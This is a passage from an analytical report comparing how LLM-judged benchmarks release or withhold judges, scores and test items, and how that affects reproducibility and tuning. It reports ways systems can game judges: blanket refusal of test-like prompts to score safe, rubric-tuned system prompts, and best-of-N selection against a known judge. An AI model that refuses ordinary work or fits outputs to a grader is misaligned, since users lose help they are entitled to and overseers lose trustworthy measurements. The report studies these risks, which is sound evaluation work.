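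Machine translation had this problem long before language-model judges. BLEU, the word-matching metric, is a fixed formula, but researchers ran it with different settings and often didn't report them. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (2018), Matt Post found differences of up to 1.8 points between common configurations, mainly because researchers split the reference translations into words differently. Post released SacreBLEU, a tool that prepares the references in a standard way and prints the settings used.

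A record of the settings is less useful when the judge is a language model that runs on a company's servers, because nobody else can use the model once the company withdraws it. Han and Kim expect that all five of their judges may be withdrawn, so they published every verdict. If a benchmark's makers withhold the judge scores and the judge model is then withdrawn, outsiders can't recompute the published averages from the scores or reproduce them by running the judge again.

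A judge with downloadable weights avoids this problem and can be good. *RankJudge* (2026) compared 21 judges and found that several open-weight models outranked proprietary ones. But developers can also download the judge and tune their systems to it.

In AA-Briefcase, its test of long office projects, Artificial Analysis tries to use several judges while keeping scores comparable. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share the grading, but the same judge always grades a given rubric item. Every tested model therefore faces the same mixture of judges, and no single company's model decides the result. The grading still depends on three hosted models staying available.

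Artificial Analysis's version of a legal benchmark by the company Harvey shows how quickly scores become incomparable. Artificial Analysis worked with Harvey on the current version, but warns that its scores can't be compared directly with Harvey's. The Artificial Analysis version uses three judges who see the full instructions, while Harvey uses one judge who sees only the task's title. The Artificial Analysis version also rejects files with slightly wrong names. Its scores can't be compared with those from the firm's previous version either.

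Publishing the generations makes it easier to change judges, because anyone can grade the old answers with the new judge and compare old and new models on the same scale.

### GDPval: public tasks, three ways of grading

Outsiders may seem to have already assessed OpenAI's GDPval independently. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,320 work tasks, such as writing a legal brief or planning a stage layout, from 44 occupations. OpenAI published the prompts and input files for 220 of them. The main measure is how often experts in the occupation consider a model's work at least as good as a human professional's. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, scored 47.6%.

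OpenAI also offered an automatic grader as an online service, so outsiders could use the judge without having a copy of it. The grader ran on GPT-5 and agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. This measure gives half credit when only one of the two graders calls a tie, so a grader that always called a tie would score at least 50%. The automatic grader agreed less with the experts on outputs from OpenAI's own stronger models. It also couldn't grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons such as their need for internet access.

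OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) calls the grader experimental and less reliable than experts, and OpenAI did not replace the experts with it. Outsiders who used the service would still have depended on OpenAI's model to judge rival companies' work.

Artificial Analysis runs the 220 public tasks without that service. It has each model do the work with its own software, then shows a judge two models' results and asks which is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 share the judging. The outcomes become Elo ratings, in which the gap between two models predicts how often one beats the other. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866 points and Meta's Muse Wonder Full second with 1,857. A nine-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons, and each rating had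 a margin of error of about 25 points.

The public tasks made this independent assessment of current models possible. But it doesn't check OpenAI's results, because Artificial Analysis graded new outputs and compared models with each other instead of with human professionals. An Elo rating of 1,866 therefore doesn't show whether a model's work is as good as an expert's, which is what GDPval was designed to measure.

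*BRIDGE* (2026), a study of how long tasks take people, graded GDPval in another way. It used Gemini 3 Pro to score each result from 1 to 5 and counted a 4 or 5 as success. The judge didn't have the human professionals' work for comparison, so *BRIDGE* describes the scores as at best a proxy for the experts' preferences.

Even the ratings from Artificial Analysis aren't comparable over time. Its first version used Gemini 3 Pro as the only judge, and the leading model, GPT-5.2, had 1,428 points, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The firm reset the scale in June 2026, as systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* describes. The difference between 1,428 and 1,866 therefore doesn't measure progress.

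To test whether outsiders could reproduce OpenAI's results, someone would need the original model outputs and the human professionals' work. Patwardhan and colleagues list neither among the parts they released. GDPval is good evidence that public queries let outsiders build a useful test of their own, but not that outsiders can confirm OpenAI's results.

### The cost of grading again

Grading text with a language model is cheap. Han and Kim spent about $157 on about 60,000 verdicts, roughly a quarter of a cent each. At that rate, grading all the Arena-Hard answers once would cost about $80. Long documents and stronger judges cost more, but a university group could usually afford to re-score a benchmark of short answers with several judges.

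Human grading can be far more expensive. Each GDPval comparison took an expert more than an hour on average. OpenAI collected three outputs per task and had three experts grade each one, which makes 1,980 comparisons for one model, or roughly 2,000 hours. Outsiders who want to check a judge on such tasks will have to use a small sample.

Re-scoring also covers only models whose answers are in the release. To assess a new model, outsiders have to run it on the queries, which can cost much more than grading when each task takes an agent many steps. They also have to re-score the older models with the same judge to compare them with the new one.

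## Which release designs are in use, and what does each protect?

Benchmark makers differ in what they withhold. MLCommons hides its judge, while *M-GATE* hides its test items and publishes its judges' prompts. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models tell users what they want to hear, is the most open of the three. Its release includes a file of graded conversations for training new judges, which is the use that makers who withhold scores are trying to prevent.

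The table compares these three releases with Redpine's biomedical questions and with C-SafeQA, the Chinese safety benchmark from *Who Judges the Judges?*

| Release | What outsiders get | What the makers keep | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons | Rubric, grading steps, judge error rates, aggregate scores | Prompts, generations, judge scores and most of the judge configuration | Tuning and misuse |
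| C-SafeQA | Queries, generations, reference labels, outputs of seven judges | The reference judge's prompts and an internal safety policy | Protecting the policy and the tools used to build the test |
| Redpine | Queries, reference answers, generations, two judges' verdicts | Experts' labels and one judge's probabilities | None |
| M-GATE | Method, judge prompts, leaderboard, sample items | Live test items and the notes for scoring them | Contamination |
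| FIGS | Scenarios, judge, 1,000 graded conversations | No part of the test itself | None needed |

### A public rubric and a private judge

The MLCommons judge first checks for a refusal and decodes any disguised text. It then gives the response two scores from 0 to 2, one for treating harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for helping someone carry it out. In most hazard categories, a 2 on either scale makes the response a violation. Maple and colleagues publish this procedure but withhold the models, prompts and decision thresholds that carry it out, to prevent tuning. JailbreakBench, an earlier test of the same kind, instead requires open release for submissions.

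The public rubric still gives developers an easy way to improve a system's result. A clear refusal gets 0 on both scales, so the system can refuse anything that looks like a test prompt, harmful or not. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that a system that does nothing is trivially safe, and advise reading safety results alongside measures of capability.

In place of judge scores, readers get two error rates. Compared with human labels, the judge passed 16.4% of the responses that were violations and flagged 37.9% of those that were safe. If v is the share of responses that really are violations, these rates imply

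share flagged = 0.836 × v + 0.379 × (1 − v)

which can never be lower than 37.9%, even if every response is safe. Yet the judge flagged only 18.65% of the responses to attack prompts in the benchmark, and 11.08% of those to ordinary prompts. The published error rates therefore can't apply to the benchmark's own responses. The human labels cover 859 responses to just 15 base prompts, and those responses may have been much harder to grade. To find out how often the judge was wrong in the actual results, someone would need its scores for a sample of the benchmark's responses, along with human labels for the same sample.

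Authorised auditors and researchers can see the full records under controlled conditions. Maple and colleagues give only one example, a member organisation's review of how the attacks were implemented, and that review doesn't test the judge.

Who gets this access also matters. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how MLCommons built the safety benchmark on which this one is based, in a working group open to anyone, with many participants from AI companies. Researchers at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA co-authored the newer benchmark, and two of the eight tested systems come from Google. Nothing suggests that this affected the results, but MLCommons could reassure readers by listing everyone who has seen the judge configuration. It did exclude the judge's own models from the tested group, so no model graded itself.

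MLCommons grades every system relative to a fixed reference system, so if the judge is too strict with both, part of its error cancels out. This helps with comparisons within a release but not between releases. The attacks lowered the share of safe responses by 19.8 points in version 0.5 and by 7.57 points in version 1.0, but the systems, prompts and judge had all changed. Because the responses are private, outsiders can't regrade the old ones with the new judge to see how much of the difference comes from the judge.

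### Public labels from a private judge

C-SafeQA publishes a private judge's labels but not the judge, almost the reverse of what MLCommons does. Four models each answered 9,415 queries, giving 37,660 responses. Every response has a reference label (safe, unsafe or disputed) and the raw output of seven other judges. The reference labels combine the verdicts of several models, and three experts checked samples of the labels blind. The makers withhold the prompts for the reference judge, the software that processed its verdicts, and the links between the queries and their internal safety policy.

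With these files, outsiders can recompute how often each of the seven judges departs from the reference labels. They can also rerun the judges, because the makers released the prompts, settings and model versions. *Who Judges the Judges?* promises no more than this, and outsiders can't reconstruct how the reference labels were produced.

Keeping the prompts private does little to stop anyone from imitating the reference judge. The C-SafeQA release contains about half as many labels as Chang and colleagues used to train their close imitation of GPT-5's grading. Its labels come without written explanations, so a surrogate would have less to learn from. The makers do protect the policy, which they broke down into 269 specific risks, and the tools that disguise harmful queries.

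Under this design, outsiders who want to test a fifth model can't run the reference judge, so they can't get reference labels for that model's responses. They have to choose among the seven public judges, and on the disguised queries none of these was best at both catching unsafe responses and avoiding false alarms. So C-SafeQA is a good test of judges, but outsiders can't easily keep it going as a leaderboard of models.

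### Public verdicts without the experts' labels

Redpine's question set measures whether the company's scientific search helps a model answer medical questions. Two judge models, Claude Sonnet 5 and TypeSafe's Jev, decided whether each answer stated, contradicted or didn't address each fact in the reference. According to *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, access to Redpine's search raised the share of facts stated by 10.0 points with Sonnet 5 as the judge and by 9.5 points with Jev. Jev found about twice as many contradictions as Sonnet 5, but this hardly changed the difference between answers written with and without search. Both judges' verdicts are public, so readers can verify these results.

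Outsiders can't verify the comparison with human experts. Three experts labelled a sample of the answers, and Sonnet 5 agreed with their majority on 90% of 144 facts, while Jev agreed on 85%. But the experts often disagreed with one another about whether an answer stated a fact, and their agreement was only 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Redpine had decided in advance to call a judge adequate only if the experts reached 0.80, so it drew no conclusion about either judge. With the labels, outsiders could see which facts divided the experts and whether the judges made mistakes where the experts were unanimous.

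Redpine doesn't explain why it withholds the labels. The experts' privacy is unlikely to be the reason, since the company published anonymised expert ratings from another of its tests. Fear of tuning isn't a convincing reason either, because the labels cover answers to only 40 of the 179 questions and developers already have every reference answer. These labels would probably help outsiders with checking more than anything else Redpine could add to the release, while also being the least useful addition for developers' tuning.

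### Private items with public judge prompts

In *M-GATE*'s translation task, a model translates an English sentence into another language and back. Three judges from different companies grade how much of the meaning survived, from 1 to 5, and the benchmark averages their grades. *M-GATE* publishes the prompts and the rubric but withholds the English sentences and its scoring anchors, which are notes for the judges on the intended meaning.

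Keeping the sentences private stops models from memorising the test, but developers can still tune to the judges. A developer could write similar sentences and notes, grade translations with the published prompts, and train on the results. MLCommons protects its judge against this, although developers could still tune to its rubric.

*M-GATE*'s items also become less private with each test, because the benchmark's makers don't replace them and have to send the sentences to the company that runs the model. They choose terms that forbid training on the data or storing it, but not every company offers such terms. By August 2026, the makers had tested 53 models.

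The companies that supply the three judges in *M-GATE* presumably receive its scoring anchors, and the benchmark also tests models from those companies. A benchmark with a hosted judge and private references may therefore disclose those references to some of the companies whose models it tests. The damage is limited because the tested models never receive the anchors. The benchmark's makers could prevent the disclosure by running a downloadable judge on their own computers.

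Outsiders can't reproduce a score, so they must rely on other evidence. Professional annotators graded 300 of the translations, in 12 of the 29 target languages, and the judges agreed with these annotators about as closely as the annotators agreed with one another. The makers also publish 10 to 20 sample grammar items per language that were never part of the live test. They number the versions of the judge panel and freeze subsets of the items to keep results comparable over time.

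Companies can arrange to have an unreleased model tested. If a company could test many versions this way and release the best, *M-GATE* would have the same problem as Chatbot Arena, and private items would not help.

### A score file for training judges

FIGS has 500 scenarios in which a simulated user puts pressure on a model over five messages, for example to blame a colleague without evidence. The judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, reads the whole conversation and gives the model two grades from 1 to 4, one for sycophancy (giving in to the user or flattering them) and one for how well it acknowledges the user's feelings. Anyone can download the judge, and it comes in a fixed software package so that it can't change without notice.

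Pulipaka and colleagues tuned their grading prompts for two judge models, and they say other models may agree less well with human graders when using the same prompts. They therefore released 1,000 graded conversations that others can use to calibrate a new judge, give it examples or train it. Releasing them makes the benchmark less dependent on one model, which is also a goal of makers who withhold their scores.

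The file adds little to the risk of overfitting, because anyone can run the judge on as many conversations as they like. Pulipaka and colleagues warn that using the judge to reward a model or filter training data would teach the model to satisfy the judge's reading of their rules. They ask others to use FIGS only for evaluation, but they cannot enforce this.

One of their experiments shows how much a developer could improve a model's scores using only the rubric. They wrote a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and adjusted it by hand to do well on both scales, without training any model. The table shows the share of sycophancy scenarios that each model failed.

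| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt written for the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 24.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% | 28.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 8.2% |

The models also acknowledged users' feelings at least as well as before. Some of the improvement is probably real, since the prompt asks for sensible things such as holding a position under pressure. But the same judge graded both sets of conversations, so we can't tell from the figures which answers are better and which merely fit the rubric. Pulipaka and colleagues say this isn't an independent test.

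The second scale makes one-sided tuning visible. A different prompt, which told the models only to put accuracy first, cut Gemini's sycophancy failures to 7.4% but raised its failures to acknowledge feelings from 5.5% to 41.8%. On a benchmark that measured only sycophancy, this prompt would have looked like the better of the two.

### Several judges at once

A benchmark maker who uses several judges can average their grades, publish them separately, or do both. *M-GATE* averages them, while C-SafeQA and Redpine publish each judge's verdicts separately.

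Averaging reduces overfitting less than one might expect. In the earlier example, a developer who chose the best of 16 answers with the benchmark's own judge got a score that was about 0.4 too high. Suppose the benchmark now averages three judges, whose errors are each as large as before and correlate with one another at 0.6. The variance of the average error is then

0.25 × (1 + 2 × 0.6) / 3 = 0.183

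compared with 0.25 for one judge. If all three judges are public and the developer chooses answers by their average, the score is about 0.30 too high. Even with a very large panel it would be about 0.25 too high, because averaging doesn't remove the errors that the judges share. A single private judge does slightly better, at 0.24, if the developer has to choose with some other judge. Making the three-judge panel private as well would again give 0.24.

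Separate grades let readers see when a result depends on the choice of judge. Pulipaka and colleagues reran SycEval, an older sycophancy test, on 400 questions. The original grader, GPT-4o, labeled 93 of the replies sycophantic. Gemini 3.8 Flash, given the same replies and instructions, labeled 40 sycophantic, and only 29 replies were labeled sycophantic by both. A release with one judge would have reported a rate of either 23% or 10%, with no sign that another judge would more than halve or double it.

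Separate grades can also expose overfitting. If a system does much better with one judge than with the others, its developers may have tuned it to that judge. Developers who know this can tune to all the judges at once, but that is harder and limits how much they can exploit any one judge's quirks.

### Secrecy with an end date

Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, propose keeping a test secret only until the results are in. They model their plan on school olympiads such as the International Mathematical Olympiad:

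1. The organisers collect tasks from volunteers, who may not enter a model themselves, and seal them.
2. They publish a hash of the sealed file. This is a short code computed from the contents, and almost any change to the file would produce a different code.
3. Developers submit a fixed version of their model without knowing the tasks or even what kind of tasks to expect.
4. The organisers run every model with the same software and settings.
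5. They publish the rankings with a short report, and later release the tasks, the scoring scripts and the evaluation software.

Developers can't tune a model to tasks they have never seen, and they can't submit many versions and keep the best. Once the material is public, anyone can look for errors. If the organisers find a scoring bug during the event, they have to disclose it and rerun all the models. Parts of this plan are already in use. TREC has long given participants new topics and judged their entries centrally, and other yearly competitions reveal their test data only during the evaluation period. But nobody has yet tried the full plan, and Cruz and Aji present no results.

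The plan works less well for commercial models that developers won't hand over. The organisers would have to send the tasks to the company's servers, where they can't see whether the model has changed or is using hidden tools. Cruz and Aji would therefore report the results for these models separately, as having lower assurance. Under their sample rules, the organisers would also release only aggregate logs for these models after the event, so outsiders might never see the individual grades for many of the leading systems.

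Cruz and Aji's plan uses new tasks each year to keep developers from memorising answers. If a language model does the grading and the organisers publish its prompt, they would have to change the judge each year too, because developers could otherwise tune to it before the next event. Cruz and Aji would avoid some of this problem by preferring tasks that a program can check, and they advise against making a language-model judge the sole authority.

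A maker could apply the same idea to the judge scores alone by publishing a hash of the score file with the leaderboard, then releasing the file a year later. Readers could use the hash to verify that nobody had changed the scores in the meantime, but not that the scores were right. Auto-Judge and the proposal for item-level releases include similar delays.

A related option is to replace a private judge from time to time and publish the old one with all its scores. This protects the new judge only if its mistakes differ from the old one's. In the best-of-16 example, if the two judges' errors correlate at 0.6, the retired judge is no more useful to a developer than any other outside judge. If the replacement is an updated version of the old judge and the correlation is 0.9, the new judge overrates the chosen answers by 0.36, nearly as much as if the developer had used the new judge itself.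 The makers should also have both judges grade the same set of old answers. Otherwise a change of judge could look like a change in the models, as the SycEval figures show.

### Blinded evaluation

In blinded evaluation, developers submit their system to the organisers, who run it on unpublished material that the developers never see and return a score. TIRA is a platform for evaluations of this kind, which Dietz and colleagues recommend.

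This design protects the queries and references as well as the judge, but the returned scores can still reveal something about the judge if developers are allowed to submit often. A service that grades individual answers, as OpenAI's did for GDPval, reveals much more. MLCommons plans to offer its benchmark as a service. How well that protects its private judge will depend on how many tests customers can run and how detailed their results are.

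Outsiders can't check the results of a blinded evaluation unless the organisers keep the records and let someone examine them. The organisers' mistakes also affect every participant. But results stay comparable for as long as the organisers keep the same items and judge. The organisers can also rerun an old system alongside a new one if the old system's developers handed over the software. If the organisers only had access to the old system through a company's servers, it may no longer exist.

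### Reasons other than tuning

Some benchmark makers have good reasons to withhold scores that have nothing to do with overfitting.

Judge scores from a safety benchmark may help people do harm. If released with the prompts and responses, they would show which prompts got dangerous answers and from which system. MLCommons treated each decision to publish as irreversible and judged it by the worst harm that could realistically follow. This is a strong argument for withholding scores from a test about weapons, but it hardly applies to a test about translation or financial analysis.

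Maple and colleagues also withhold results because they don't consider them accurate enough. Child-safety experts told them that results for individual systems on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that work against it. MLCommons expects to publish these results in future, but only with margins of error. It can't calculate the margins properly yet, because each category has only 24 base prompts and the judge returns a yes or no without a confidence score. Until then, readers get averages over all systems.

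Contracts can also prevent release, as they did for Fox and colleagues' run on commercial products. A model's licence may forbid benchmarking. Under MLCommons' policy, the developer of an openly available model could have refused publication only on this ground, and none did. The company behind a judge model may also restrict what customers do with its output, for example by forbidding them to train competing models on it. Such a clause would matter for a file like FIGS's, which is meant for training judges. But a ban on training does not itself forbid publication, and terms differ between companies and change over time. A maker who cites such terms should name the clause so that readers can check whether it covers judge scores.

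Commercial value is probably a common reason for withholding material, though makers seldom say so. C-SafeQA's makers keep an internal safety policy that may be useful to their companies. Redpine's public file doesn't show how close Jev's verdicts were, which makes Jev harder to copy, whether or not that was the purpose. An evaluator that sells its grading has a similar interest in keeping its judge private. That interest is legitimate, but it isn't evidence that secrecy makes the scores more accurate.

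### How the designs compare

The ratings below are judgements. Resistance to tuning means resistance to both memorising the test and overfitting to its judge. Checkability is what people outside the benchmark's team can verify, and comparability is whether they can compare a new model's score with an old one.

| Design | Example | Resistance to tuning | Checkability | Comparability over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
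| Private judge and items, public rubric | MLCommons | Fairly high, but the rubric is a target | Low for the public, higher for authorised reviewers | Good within a release, poor after a change of judge |
| Public labels, private reference judge | C-SafeQA | Low | High for the published analysis, low for the origin of the labels | Low, as new models can't get reference labels |
| Public judges and verdicts, private expert labels | Redpine | Low | High for the scores, low for the judges' accuracy | Medium, as the judge models may change or disappear |
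| Private items, public judge prompts | M-GATE | High against memorising, low against tuning to the judges | Low | High while the same judge panel is available |
| Public judge and graded examples | FIGS | Low | High | High until developers tune to it |
| Separate scores from several judges | C-SafeQA, Redpine | Low to medium | High | Fairly high, as one judge can drop out |
| Sealed tasks, released after the event | Cruz and Aji (proposal) | High until the release | Low at first, then high | Low, as every event needs new tasks |
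| Private judge, published on retirement | None | Medium, depending on how different the next judge is | Low at first, then high | High if both judges grade the same answers |
| Blinded evaluation | TIRA | High if developers get little feedback | Low without an audit | High while the items and judge stay the same |
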